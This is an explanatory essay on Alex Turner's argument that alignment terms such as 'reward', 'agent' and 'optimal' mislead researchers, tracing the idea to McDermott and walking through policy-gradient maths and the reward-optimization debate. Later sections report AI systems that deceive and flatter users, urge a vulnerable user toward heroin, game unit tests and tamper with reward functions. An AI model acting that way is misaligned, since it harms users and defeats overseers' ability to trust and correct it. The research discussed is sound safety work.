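# Alex Turner's "Dreams of AI Alignment": how names such as "reward" can mislead

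## What the post argues and where its idea comes from

*Dreams of AI alignment* is a short essay that Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, posted in February 2024 on LessWrong, an internet forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. Turner argues that the field's technical vocabulary misleads the people who use it. Words such as "reward", "agent" and "optimal" have everyday meanings that imply more about an AI system than anyone has shown, and researchers end up believing what the words imply. Turner's subtitle calls such words "suggestive names".

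Many of the words Turner questions come from reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by letting it act and scoring what it does. The system that acts is called a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. In present-day systems the rule is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Suppose a company wants a language model to write better code. The situation is a programming problem plus whatever the model has written so far, and an action is the next fragment of text. The model writes a whole program, drawing each fragment according to its own probabilities. Separate software runs the program against some tests and outputs a number called the reward, which might be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The training algorithm then calculates which small change to each parameter would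 have made the choices in that attempt more probable. It adjusts the parameters in that direction if the attempt scored better than comparable ones, and in the opposite direction if it scored worse. After many thousands of rounds, the model passes the tests more often.

In this basic setup, the reward goes to the training algorithm. The network does not receive it as an input, and after training there need not be any reward. Engineers wrote the scoring software and the training algorithm line by line and can read them, but nobody wrote the trained network that way, and researchers can only partly work out what goes on inside it.

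"AI accident risk" is the risk that an AI system causes a catastrophe by pursuing something its makers did not intend. It excludes cases where someone intends the harm, such as a criminal using a chatbot to plan an attack. Arguments for accident risk have to predict what kind of system training will produce. For most of the field's history, the people making these arguments had no such systems to examine. They worked from descriptions of training, so their conclusions could depend heavily on the words in those descriptions.

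### A loop named UNDERSTAND

Turner took the complaint from McDermott's (1976) *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, a six-page memo published in the newsletter of a computing society's special interest group on AI. McDermott wrote it as an insider of a field "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". Jocelyn Paine (2009), in a column with the same title, summarises the memo's three main targets. The first is the belief that a program's parts would solve its problems if they could communicate in natural language. The second is the habit of treating the known faults of a program's first version as if the second version already existed. Turner uses only the third, which McDermott called wishful mnemonics.

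A mnemonic here is the name a programmer gives to a piece of a program as a reminder of its purpose. Such names do no harm in ordinary programming, and McDermott even calls the practice "liberating and enlightening" in the passage Turner quotes. A routine named SORT sorts a list, everyone knows what sorting is, and anyone can check the result. But in AI research, nobody yet knows how to implement what the name refers to. A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate, and is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". The researcher is also the person most likely to be fooled by the name.

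McDermott offered two remedies. The researcher can call the loop G0034, a meaningless label, and then try to convince somebody that it implements some part of understanding. Or the researcher can name the loop after what the code does. McDermott's example is NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER, for a program that finds intersections in networks of nodes. That name makes the theory visible, so readers can ask whether finding such intersections amounts to understanding anything, instead of assuming it does because the loop is called UNDERSTAND.

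Both remedies leave open whether the loop understands. "Until proven innocent" allows for acquittal. The complaint is that somebody chose the name without arguing that it fits, and such a name can still turn out to be accurate.

McDermott also criticised Conniver, a programming language that McDermott had helped to design. It used the word CONTEXTS for what were really multiple databases, a choice McDermott calls "dumb" in the memo because it implied that understanding a sentence in context would be easy. As a warning, McDermott cites the behaviourists, psychologists who redefined "learning" and "response" in terms of observable behaviour and, in McDermott's view, ended up in a consistent dream world "lost to science". McDermott also jokes that researchers in mechanical translation, whose American funding had collapsed in the 1960s, might still have been drawing government money if they had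 called their work word-by-word text manipulation. The joke illustrates how a grand name sets a standard by which others will later judge the work.

### The essay behind the title

Turner's title comes from *Dreams of AI Design*, an essay on what counts as explaining a mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, published it in August 2008, the year before he founded LessWrong. Yudkowsky argues that to build a mind, a designer must reduce the mental to the non-mental, and that most would-be designers stop short without noticing. The main example starts from Aristotle, who thought that the brain cooled the blood and that humans, with their larger brains, were therefore calmer and more contemplative. A designer could draw an arrow between a box labelled "cold blood" and another labelled "contemplativeness". But the diagram would not explain contemplativeness in non-mental terms, so if someone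 asked what the contemplative machine would do next, the designer could answer only by imagining what it is like to be contemplative.

Yudkowsky uses chess as a contrast. Describing a good move as a prudent one, or one likely to win, is circular, and a programmer can't write code from it. A programmer can write code for a minimax search tree, a procedure that works through possible moves and replies and picks the move whose worst outcome is least bad. Yudkowsky considers designs that consist of labelled boxes, or of data tokens with names like "apple", to be only dreams, because a person can imagine them but cannot translate them into transistors.

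Turner sums up Yudkowsky's essay as a warning against "imputing meaning to nonsense by using suggestive names", but most of the essay is about false explanation, and only its last few paragraphs fit that summary well. A commenter under Turner's post, called "mesaoptimizer", doubted that the essay was adequate for Turner's purpose. The commenter reads Yudkowsky as teaching people to make sure that a symbol stands for something. Alignment researchers' symbols often do, the commenter argues, since updates to a network's parameters really happen. The researchers make the subtler mistake of treating that process as identical with some vaguer notion they already had, such as "optimization pressure". The objection seems right, and it makes McDermott a closer source for Turner's idea than Yudkowsky. Turner does share a technique with Yudkowsky, who recommends "rationalist's Taboo", in which a speaker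 gives up a troublesome word and has to say what it refers to. In a comment exchange about "goal-directed optimizers" (systems that choose actions by how well the foreseen results serve a goal), Turner taboos that phrase and replaces it with the deliberately empty label "worldview-421".

### From old programs to trained networks

Lipton and Steinhardt had already applied McDermott's complaint to machine learning in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), where they credit his 1976 memo. They describe "suggestive definitions", new technical terms whose everyday meanings carry connotations that nobody has argued for. Their examples include "curiosity" and "fear" as names for training techniques, "thought vectors", and "fairness" as a name for a simple statistic of a model's predictions. They add that once a suggestive term has a technical meaning, every later author confuses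 readers either by using it or by replacing it. They also fault an equation in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a central book on AI risk, for treating "intelligence" and "optimization power" as though each were a single measurable quantity.

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes the UNDERSTAND passage and extends its argument to benchmarks. Researchers had named tests after the skills they hoped to measure, such as reading comprehension. Models then beat human scores on those tests, and headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. AI systems have improved enormously since 2021, so Mitchell's examples of what they could not do are out of date, but that progress doesn't make it any sounder to infer that a model has a skill from the name of a test. Mitchell also considers the defence that experts know such words are only shorthand,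 and replies that the shorthand can "unconsciously shape" how even experts think about their systems. The headlines are evidence of confusion among the public, but Mitchell has no comparable evidence of the effect on experts.

McDermott, Lipton and Steinhardt, and Mitchell mostly worried that flattering names make AI look more capable than it is. Turner worries that the names make it look as if training will produce a mind with wants and a single goal, the kind many people fear. The remedy also changes, because McDermott's programmer could read the loop and rename it, but a researcher usually cannot say which computation inside a trained network deserves a name like NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER. The researcher can accurately describe only the procedure that produced the network, and so is tempted to describe the network in words that belong to the procedure.

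### How a name turns into a conclusion

The post is mostly a list of about twenty terms with short comments, set between extracts from McDermott and a personal closing passage, and the reader has to piece the reasoning together from the comments. Roughly, the argument is that a researcher who needs a word for something new borrows one from psychology, economics or common speech. People still associate the word with its old meaning, whatever the technical definition. Somebody then draws a conclusion that follows from the old meaning but not from the definition. Because the conclusion sounds like common knowledge, nobody checks whether it holds for the mechanism.

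Training a model with "reward" only makes high-scoring behaviour more probable, but the word can suggest that the model wants the reward, because in the study of animal learning a reward is typically something the animal wants, such as food. If the score on a programming test is called a reward, it is easy to infer that the model would deceive its makers to get high scores. Whether the trained network also represents the score and aims at it is a separate question, which Turner had taken up in a 2022 essay and which only evidence about trained networks can answer.

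Few people dispute that the words have misleading overtones, but it is less clear how often competent researchers draw the bad conclusion from them. Turner relies on experience here. Turner had read Yudkowsky's essay and still "utterly failed" to avoid the same mistakes, which wasted probably about 3,000 hours, according to a later comment. In another comment, Turner describes concluding that other people were confused after noticing the words, talking with the people who used them, and repeatedly finding errors of reasoning that matched the words' faults. This is better than guessing at confusion from vocabulary alone, but it is still one person's testimony, and Turner judges both the words and the errors. An error that matches a word may also have another cause. For example, people who already picture AI systems as scheming minds may like words that suit that picture.

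Turner grants that some of the terms are useful and that communication requires some of them, and he does not ask anyone to stop using the vocabulary. He asks readers to use more exact phrases "at least in your private thoughts", where a long description can become a single concept with practice.

### Two claims and a warning

In one sentence near the end, Turner goes much further and writes that much of the argument for AI accident risk rests on "subtle word games". The claim about names requires evidence that the words lead people into errors they would otherwise have avoided, but that evidence would not establish this claim about risk. To support it, one has to replace the suggestive names in the main arguments for accident risk with neutral descriptions and show that the conclusions no longer follow. The word "reward" could have confused many people in the field, and there could still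 be a sound argument for worry that works without it.

The researcher Ryan Greenblatt drew this distinction in a comment, agreeing that many of the terms are suggestive but rejecting the claim about risk. Greenblatt thought that arguments for the first claim were not much evidence for the second, and that readers might miss this. Turner replied that the essay was not trying to support the claim about risk: "I was mentioning another belief of mine." Turner still held that belief, but the post only states it, while giving reasons for the claim about names.

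Turner also criticizes LessWrong itself. When Turner started posting there in 2018, Turner assumed that the community was careful and would not easily let undeserved connotations into its work. By 2024 Turner thought that the community had failed at this, perceived defensiveness whenever anyone pointed out such mistakes, and had given up on communicating with most people who had been there for more than about three years. McDermott ended more gently, calling most AI workers responsible people who did good work in a difficult field and expecting that other fields would turn out to have faults as bad. Turner closes by advising readers to distrust the community's concepts, and adds: "Do not trust me, if you have the time. Verify." This is consistent with the post's argument, since a reader who accepted the list on Turner's authority would be repeating the mistake.

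### The later version

Turner keeps a revised version of the essay on a personal website. It is undated but probably dates from late 2024 or after, because it has a new entry on "reasoning" models, a term that came into wide use around then. It also adds "hallucination", the usual word for a model's confident falsehoods. It keeps the extracts from McDermott, most of the list and the advice about private thoughts. Turner also changed the gloss on "reward" from the 2024 version's "implied to be favorable-influence-in-decision-making" to "implied to be an attractive quantity to the decision-maker", which is easier to follow and describes the supposed error more precisely.

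Turner's cuts are the larger change. He removed the sentence about word games, the account of lost trust, the statement that the community has failed, and the instruction to verify. In their place he writes that bad habits have held back clear thinking in the alignment community for years, and adds, "Let's do better." The revised essay therefore makes only the claim about names. Turner gives no reason for the cuts and doesn't withdraw the claim about risk anywhere in the new text. He may have changed his mind, but the answer to Greenblatt would also explain the cuts, because if Turner never meant the essay to support that claim, he had good reason to remove it.

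## The terms on Turner's list and the phrases proposed in their place

Turner lists the terms in *Dreams of AI alignment* in no particular order and leaves several without comment. Most of them can be grouped by what they may lead a reader to assume about an AI system: that it has a will, that it has a goal stored inside it, that there was an intention behind its training, or that it performs well.

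### A will and a goal

In reinforcement learning, "agent" means whatever selects the actions, as opposed to the environment that responds to them. A printed table with one move for every position in noughts and crosses is an agent in this sense. Outside the field, the word usually means someone with purposes. Turner suspects that researchers call a trained network an agent mainly because they trained it with a reinforcement learning algorithm, and that the word then implies volition. But the choice of algorithm doesn't establish whether a network has a will. A programmer could train a second network to copy the first one's moves without reinforcement learning, and the two might behave identically.

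"Power-seeking" also has a formal meaning, in work Turner contributed to. Roughly, a policy seeks power if it tends to move into positions from which it could still reach many different outcomes. The everyday phrase describes an ambition, but a few moves that keep options open don't show that a system wants power and will pursue it in quite different settings.

Turner also lists the textbook statement that reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize "expected reward". "Expected" refers to a weighted average over possible outcomes, but a reader may imagine a system that looks forward to something. Turner later explained that he wanted readers to practise spotting a possible mistake before anyone makes it, and that he was not accusing the LessWrong community of having reasoned badly because the word hints at consciousness. Some entries on his list are therefore warnings about errors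 that nobody is known to have made.

Other terms imply that the system has a goal. In machine learning, an "objective" is the formula whose value training is meant to raise or lower. Turner objects when people confuse it with "something which strongly controls how the AI makes choices", because a network trained on a formula need not represent or consult it. In alignment research, a "mesa objective" is a goal that the trained network itself pursues, which may differ from the training objective. Turner lists it in the same entry as "inner goal" and "optimization daemon". The term distinguishes the network's goal from the formula, but asking what a network's mesa objective is assumes that it has one. Turner does not list "inner alignment", the name for the problem of getting a trained system to pursue what its makers trained it for. People can drop the phrase "inner goal" and still ask whether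 a network will behave as intended in new situations.

Turner gives the example of networks that steered a mouse through a maze towards cheese. During training, the cheese always appeared somewhere in the five-by-five region at the top right. In tests, the mouse did not reliably go to either the cheese or the corner. Turner concludes that the network had learned several goals, which he calls "shards", and that the influence of each depended on the situation, such as whether the mouse was near the cheese or near the corner. If so, it makes no sense to ask for the network's one true goal. "Shard" is also a suggestive name, and a commenter who agreed with much of the essay proposed adding it to the list.

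A harder term is "utility", which in decision theory is a number assigned to each outcome so that a consistent decision-maker always acts as if to maximize the average. These numbers can summarize the decisions without existing anywhere in the decision-maker. Turner would rather think of an "internal unit of decision-making incentivization", a function of how the system represents future events, "minted after the resolution of expected future on-policy inefficiencies" relative to its "current decision-making influences". This wording is nearly unreadable, but one of Turner's comments explains the idea. Suppose a system cares about dogs in some situations and diamonds in others. If it daydreams about dogs at work, it ends up with fewer of both, so by its own standards it does better to adopt a rule that balances them. On this view, utility is something the system works out late, for its own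 convenience, and the system would reject any rule it could foresee leading to absurd results. It would be a mistake to infer from "it has a utility function" that the system exists to maximize that function whatever the consequences.

### The discount rate

Many reinforcement learning algorithms judge an action by a weighted total of the rewards that follow it:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses. If γ is 0.9, an immediate reward of 1 adds 1 to the total, and the same reward ten steps later adds 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. So an action gets about a third as much credit for a reward that comes ten steps later as for the same reward right away.

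Economists use the same term for people's impatience. Someone who would take £35 today over £100 in ten years discounts the future by a factor of about 0.9 per year. In Turner's case γ is part of the training process, but a reader who has the economic meaning in mind can easily treat γ = 0.9 as a fact about the trained system, and conclude that it cares only a third as much about what happens ten steps ahead and won't make long plans. Turner describes this as assuming that an "external future-learning-signal multiplier will ingrain itself" into the function the AI uses to grade its plans, if it has one. He adds that people also conveniently assume that there is only one such function, that it adds up value step by step, and that it is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the present state and not on how the system got there. The last assumption fails for someone who values finishing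 what they started, because what they did earlier affects how they grade their plans.

A network trained with a low discount factor γ may well act impatiently in situations like those in training, because a low γ gives little credit to behaviour whose benefits come late. But the network may have learned only habits that happened to bring early benefits there, without a general preference for the near future, and it could then behave quite differently elsewhere. Engineers who train language models often set γ to 1, which removes the discount, yet it would be odd to conclude that those models care equally about every future moment.

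### An intention behind the training

"Outer optimizer" means the training algorithm, as distinct from any optimizer that might arise inside the network. Turner thinks the term may imply an intention and make further optimization seem desirable even when it harms generalization, which is how well the network does on cases outside its training data. Longer training on the same examples can worsen generalization because the network starts to memorise them.

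"Optimization pressure" has no agreed definition. People use it roughly for how strongly training favours whatever scores well, and it suggests a force that will eventually eliminate everything else. Turner's maze is a counterexample. Going to the corner often missed the cheese, so such a force should have produced a mouse that always went to the cheese, but training did not. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that anyone reasons this way, because it would imply that a network that memorised its training data would nearly always win. Another commenter wanted people to avoid the word "optimize" more often and instead describe the feedback loop's steps, when it operates, whether its effect changes from one round to the next, and what else it affects.

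A "simplicity prior" is a built-in tendency to favour simpler solutions. Turner complains of amateurs who debate whether "schemers" would be "simpler" than "saints", sometimes without knowing that a field of machine learning studies which solutions networks favour. The shortness of the English sentence "It wants power" doesn't indicate how easily training would produce a network that fits it.

### "Optimal" and "converged"

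An optimal policy achieves the highest expected total reward in a given environment, so it may be terrible if the engineer chose a bad reward. The word "optimal" suggests that the policy is excellent and that training ends at the optimum. Someone who believes training ends there will predict a trained system's behaviour by working out what would score highest, even if training never came close to producing that behaviour.

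Turner proposes two replacements. The first is "artifact equilibrated under policy update operations", meaning a network that further training no longer changes. The second is a "set of sequential actions which have subjectively maximal expected utility" relative to some entity's "imputed beliefs", meaning the plan that looks best given the beliefs we attribute to that entity. A network can stop changing while its policy is still mediocre, so the first phrase is not a synonym for "optimal". This difference is useful because a speaker who tries to substitute the phrase for "optimal" has to decide whether they mean the best possible policy or only the one that training reached.

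A commenter pointed out that people already say "converged" for the first meaning. Turner disliked the word because it seemed to imply that the optimal policy was inevitable. The commenter replied that in mathematics, convergence means only that the distance to some limit point shrinks to zero. There can be several such points, none has to be optimal, and the starting point may determine which one a process reaches. Turner agreed. He had read something into a technical term that its definition doesn't include, which is the mistake his essay warns against.

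### Names that reassure

Not every entry makes AI sound more dangerous. "Training" and "learning" suggest a pupil who absorbs the intended lesson. "Attention" is a calculation that weights some parts of a text more heavily than others, but the name suggests a person concentrating. The phrase "LLMs are predictors" (LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots) can reassure people because a thing that only predicts does not seem to act. Turner objects to its use to discount good behavior. When a model appears to behave well, some people say that it only predicts human values and does not act on them. In both cases, the speaker infers what the model does from what its makers trained it to do.

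One commenter remarked that people judge these names according to what they already believe about AI, so an optimist will find them biased while a pessimist will see helpful metaphors that people occasionally take too literally. That is a reason to examine particular inferences. With the discount rate, for example, readers can check what γ does from the formula, whatever they think about the danger of AI. A name can also be tested against data. A commenter who wanted to add "human-level knowledge" to the list reported that different measures of how hard a task is for humans correlate at only about 0.05 to 0.3, which suggests that they aren't measuring one thing.

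### Objections to replacing the words

Turner's simplest proposal is to replace "reward" with "reinforcement". The word comes from the behaviourists, whose redefinitions McDermott mocked, and Turner admits that it is "not a perfectly neutral technical word". But it describes an effect on behaviour and leaves open whether the system likes anything.

The longer phrases drew more resistance. One commenter argued that verbose terms use up working memory, leaving less room for new thoughts, and that people will adopt new names only if they are short. Turner agreed that his phrase for "optimal" is impractical in conversation, and wished the essay had distinguished between ways to think more precisely and the search for better public names. He still defended the phrase for private thought, though he said he couldn't speak for most people. Another commenter keeps two readings of a doubtful word in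 mind, a charitable guess at what the speaker means and the commenter's own understanding of the word, and objects only when one of them makes the argument fail. This is also hard work, and the commenter reported being basically unable to do it when tired.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, would use an example instead. He argues that most people who try to define a term like "optimization pressure" produce a definition that doesn't match how they use it, even when their usage is coherent. If someone says that unbounded optimization "wants to take over the world", Wentworth asks for an example. The speaker might describe a powerful AI that wants to make as many left shoes as possible, and so uses every resource it can find to make them. A critic can then ask whether anything like current AI would "want" shoes in that way, or whether taking the resources would have other downsides.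 The example still uses the word "want", but both people can see which step depends on it. A commenter who liked this approach had found that telling people to think of examples doesn't work very well. Many supposedly concrete examples bring in more suggestive terms, and listeners may mistake an incidental detail for the general point.

Another worry is that exact phrases give a false sense of knowledge. One commenter asked whether a utility function is the right way to model an agent, whether anyone can reliably attribute beliefs to a system, and what a belief is. The commenter also thought that nobody understands agency well, and that replacing "agency" with "trained by reinforcement learning" would only change the subject. The point about agency seems right. But the questions about beliefs and utility came from reading Turner's long phrase for "optimal", and the single word probably would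 not have prompted them.

Another commenter thinks people should criticise bad reasoning rather than vocabulary. This commenter uses "expectation" for a weighted average without being confused by it, and doesn't want to add a disclaimer each time. They would assume that people understand a term until they reason badly with it. Turner replied that, apart from suggesting words to people he mentors, he generally does criticise terms only when he sees an actual mistake, but that he sees such mistakes constantly and finds them closely tied to the language. He also thinks the vocabulary will inevitably mislead some people, especially new researchers. He believes he lost 3,000 hours this way himself, which is about a year and a half of full-time work. The commenter who proposed adding "shard" had also met these confusions mostly among junior people, and much less among senior researchers or those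 who had worked a lot with real models.

### The method applied to a study of manipulation

In late 2024 Turner tried the method on a new paper, *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained chatbots on ratings from users simulated by language models. According to their summary, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, each round produced thousands of conversations. They marked the top-scoring sixteenth with a thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth with a thumbs down, and trained the chatbot on those labels. Chatbots learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, and one encouraged a chef with a past overdose to take heroin before a critic's visit. When only 2% of users would reward harmful answers, the chatbot learned to give such answers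 to those users and behave properly with everyone else.

In *All of TurnTrout's Comments + Replies*, Turner argued that the paper oversold its results and found "scheming" where there was none. He objected to the claim that models learn to "surgically target" vulnerable users, because the researchers had told the model which users were gullible. He also disputed the statement that systems trained on a reward signal are "inherently incentivized to influence the source of that signal". In basic methods, Turner wrote, reinforcement learning "provides a per-datapoint learning rate modifier". The learning rate sets how far an update moves the network's parameters, so a higher reward means a bigger step towards repeating the attempt that earned it. The claim about incentives sounds less obvious when reward is described this way, and Turner asked why a network would try to maximize the modifier.

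Micah Carroll, one of the two lead authors, replied as micahcarroll and conceded several points. He had remembered "scheming" as roughly interchangeable with "strategic deception", but when he checked, he found that alignment researchers used it only for deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its makers' goals, and his paper was not about that. He also agreed that telling the model who was gullible was a poor choice, although follow-up experiments suggested that models could infer this without being told. He kept the word "deception" and called Turner's objection to it "gatekeeping of very generic words".

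Carroll continued to defend the language of incentives. He argued that reinforcement learning aims to find the optimal policy, and that in these experiments the optimal policy manipulates users, so it is reasonable to describe the training as if it were incentivizing manipulation. He wrote that "all language is lossy" and asked what different conclusion Turner's rewording led to. If the conclusion was only that training often falls short of the optimum, he argued, this was no reason to dismiss experiments in which the manipulation had appeared.

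Carroll's question is a good test of the method. In neutral terms, the training made highly rated conversations more probable, and some of those conversations contained lies or flattery, so the chatbot lied and flattered more. The main finding can be restated in these terms. The general claim that trained systems are inherently incentivized to influence their feedback "by any means possible" cannot, because nothing in the neutral description implies that a model will look for means it has never tried. In one variation, another model removed harmful conversations before training, yet the therapy chatbot still became extremely harmful, and eventually the filter was rejecting almost everything the chatbot produced. The neutral description would not lead anyone to expect this. The researchers think the chatbot extrapolated from mild replies that had scored a little better than cautious ones.

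The word "scheming" remains ambiguous. Redwood Research's *Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers* notes that people use "schemer" both for AIs that game their training to gain power later and for AIs that behave dangerously once in use.

Williams and colleagues also introduced a psychological term, "RL-induced motivated reasoning". After training, they let the models write out their reasoning before answering, and this reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. One model had information that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user, and wrote that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". "Motivated reasoning" comes from research on people who build elaborate arguments for what they already want to believe. The name describes a pattern in the models' text, but it also suggests that the model had an inclination first and then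 made excuses for it. The researchers acknowledge that the written reasoning may not reflect how a model actually reaches its answer, and leave the mechanism to future work.

Turner noticed a similar problem when describing his own plan to train models using feedback on their internal computations. He could call it training "against" a detection method, which suggests that the model will learn to evade detection, or feedback away from one kind of algorithm and towards another, which suggests that the model will improve. Both phrases described the same procedure, and he concluded, "This is why we need empirics."

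## The word "reward" and whether AI systems come to seek it

Turner analyzed the case of "reward" a year and a half before he published his list of terms. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) opens with a standard textbook's definition of reinforcement learning as learning how to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Turner thought that many people, including the textbook's authors, had gone from this description of training to the belief that a really smart system trained with reward would want reward, simply because reinforcement learning produces systems that do.

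Turner calls such a system a reward optimizer and gives a test for one. Someone who eats pizza ordinarily gets both the pizza and the reward signal that its taste sets off in the brain. If it could have only one, a reward optimizer would reliably choose the signal. The test concerns only choices, so a system could pass it without any internal representation of reward. High scores in training don't show whether a system is a reward optimizer, because doing the task in training usually brings the reward too. Turner admits in a footnote that most people would probably take the pleasure without the pizza, though he wasn't sure how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signal.

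Turner argues that reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. When pizza tastes good, the brain's learning process makes thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby" more likely in future. It would strengthen a desire for reward mainly in someone who was already eating for the sake of reward. Turner then replaces "reward" with "cognition-updater" and imagines a person who trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. It seems natural that a clever AI would seize a reward button, but once it is called a cognition-updater button, someone has to explain why the AI would want its cognition updated. An AI that had come to care about clearing up trash could foresee that pressing the button would teach it to press buttons instead, so it would leave the button alone.

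### What the update formula settles

The simplest policy gradient method is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Its update fits on one line:

Δθ = α × r × ∇ log π(a)

Here θ denotes the policy's parameters, Δθ is the change to them, α is the step size, r is the reward, and π(a) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took. The last factor, the gradient, measures how fast the logarithm of that probability rises as each parameter increases.

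Suppose a policy chooses between two actions and has one parameter, called a logit, for each. An action becomes more probable as its logit rises relative to the other. Both logits start at 0, so each action has probability 0.5. If the policy takes the first action and the reward is 1, the gradient is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the first logit and −0.5 for the second. With a step size of 0.1, the logits move to 0.05 and −0.05, and the probability of the first action rises from 0.500 to 0.525. A reward of 2 would double the step and raise the probability to 0.550, and a reward of 0 would change nothing.

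In this calculation, reward only scales the update. The two-number policy has no way to represent reward, so it cannot want it. The policy has no cognition either, so the name "cognition-updater" also implies too much. In a large network, the same update strengthens whatever computation produced the action. If that computation included the thought that a tester would like this answer, the update can strengthen that thought too. So we can't tell from the formula alone whether training will produce a reward optimizer.

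Another reason people expect reward optimizers is that some theorems guarantee an algorithm will converge to the policy with the highest possible reward. Turner answers that these theorems require conditions that real systems don't meet, such as trying every action. If the theorems applied to people, a person would eventually learn to travel across the world to take a very rewarding drug they had never tried.

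Turner also rejects the argument that because training selects for high reward, it must select for systems that want reward. He replies that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet humans don't mainly aim at that. He also imagines training a system that gets reward only for reaching a goal, which is the only red object around. That training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for getting reward. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the selection argument is enough, but training might still produce systems that want reward.

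### Whether anyone made the mistake

Turner's first example is himself, since he believed that trained AI systems would seek reward despite having written a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning. He later described a talk in which Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, presented reward maximization as the default result of training and was incredulous when Turner disagreed. A reader suggested that the two had misunderstood each other, because Bengio might have meant that training searches for a policy with high reward, while Turner meant that the resulting policy need not seek reward. Turner answered that Bengio had clearly been talking about how trained policies behave in new situations, but added that Bengio later seemed to back down.

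Another commenter thought that fewer people were confused than Turner supposed. A third recommended always distinguishing the algorithm's target from the policy's, and predicted that researchers would mostly give sensible answers if asked in those terms. A survey could easily test this prediction and would be better evidence than either side's anecdotes. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, a reply from 2023, accepts Turner's claims but points out that the people building these systems themselves aim for high reward.

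### Gwern's objection

In September 2023 Turner added a note that the essay addresses "the model-free policy gradient setting", which includes REINFORCE and its descendant PPO. Model-free methods learn which actions to take without learning to predict their results, while model-based methods learn to predict results and can use those predictions to plan. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, thinks Turner concedes most of his argument with this note. Gwern considers the class of systems it covers narrow and largely obsolete, and argues that humans and language models do optimize reward if they are smart and knowledgeable enough. In Gwern's view, a language model has learned to imitate planners from human text before reinforcement learning begins.

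Gwern also argues that the claim fails even for the methods in the note. Suppose the left of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. REINFORCE trains a simple network that has no inputs, and the network learns to pull the left lever. If someone then stops the training and swaps the rewards, the network keeps pulling the left lever. The same algorithm can also train a network that has a memory and receives its past rewards as input. After a swap, this network pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times before switching, with no further training. A model-free algorithm has therefore produced a system that keeps track of reward and pursues it.

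The example shows that you can't infer a system's aims from the name of its training algorithm. But it can't show whether the network would pass the pizza test, because pulling levers involves no task apart from getting the reward. The network also receives the reward as an input, which a language model in the basic setup does not.

Turner insists that the note limits only what the essay analysed, and that the lesson is wider. He agrees that a system optimizes reward if it searches through possible futures and scores them by the reward itself, and he says the same of AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes reward by definition. He and Gwern disagree about AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that searches ahead but mostly uses a trained network's estimates to score the positions it reaches. Turner thinks such a system pursues whatever the network has learned to value, such as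 winning or capturing pieces. Gwern replies that the network is only a shortcut for the search, and that enough searching corrects its errors and leaves the true reward. Gwern is describing what would happen with unlimited search, while Turner is describing the program that people actually run. Turner has since written that the key factor is probably how much of the computation at the time of use is search.

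Other commenters think the answer varies by system. One, whose research had focused on dopamine, expects that some systems will optimize reward and some won't, and that smarter planners will do so more accurately than humans do. Another pointed to a common procedure in which a language model writes several answers, a second model scores them, and the user gets only the top one. The procedure as a whole selects for reward, regardless of the first model's goals.

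### "Reward hacking"

By 2025 language models were often cheating on programming tests, and people called this reward hacking. Many readers took it as evidence against Turner. Olli Järviniemi, who had ranked Turner's 2022 essay among the year's best, still agreed that the definition of reward doesn't make it a system's target. But he counted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hacking of unit tests as a real example of reward-seeking.

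On December 19, 2025, Turner replied that 2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target. Amodei and colleagues had defined the term in 2016 to cover two behaviours. One is specification gaming, as when a model writes the expected answers into its code to pass the tests without solving the problem. The other is optimizing reward, as when a model overwrites its reward function to always output the largest possible number. Turner thinks nearly everything observed so far is specification gaming, which the 2022 essay was not about. He blames the word "reward" for the confusion and admits it nearly misled him too. He had drafted a post conceding that some of his predictions had failed before he remembered what they were about. This is stronger evidence for his claim about names than most of his examples, because the error is specific and he had spent years warning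 others against it.

The line between reward tampering and specification gaming is sometimes unclear. A commenter described a model that was told to make a program run faster and instead rewrote the timer to show zero. This is reward tampering if the timer is part of the reward function, but specification gaming if the timer is an input to that function. Another commenter asked why the difference matters, since a model in use will presumably have no reward signal to overwrite. Someone replied that a developer who expects true reward optimizers should work harder to protect the reward function, and that future systems may keep learning from reward while in use.

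The terminology isn't settled either. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) also distinguishes the habit of hardcoding test answers from the pursuit of reward, but calls the habit "reward-hacking". It also describes an AI that wants influence after deployment and would give up reward to get it.

To support his view that models don't tamper with their reward signal, Turner cites Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which researchers tried to nudge Claude by stages into modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, or about 0.02%. But that model is now several generations old, and a model that never tampers with its reward signal could still choose its actions for the sake of reward. Turner grants that nobody had experimental data on this possibility.

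Turner also withdrew one of his 2022 arguments. He had reasoned that a desire for reward could become a system's main goal only if it developed early in reinforcement learning, when the system would not yet know that reward exists. That may be true of a robot that starts with no knowledge. But a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so the updates can strengthen thoughts about reward that it already has. It has also read that smart AIs always try to get reward, and may behave accordingly. The misleading name could therefore become accurate, because models learn from text by people who took it literally.

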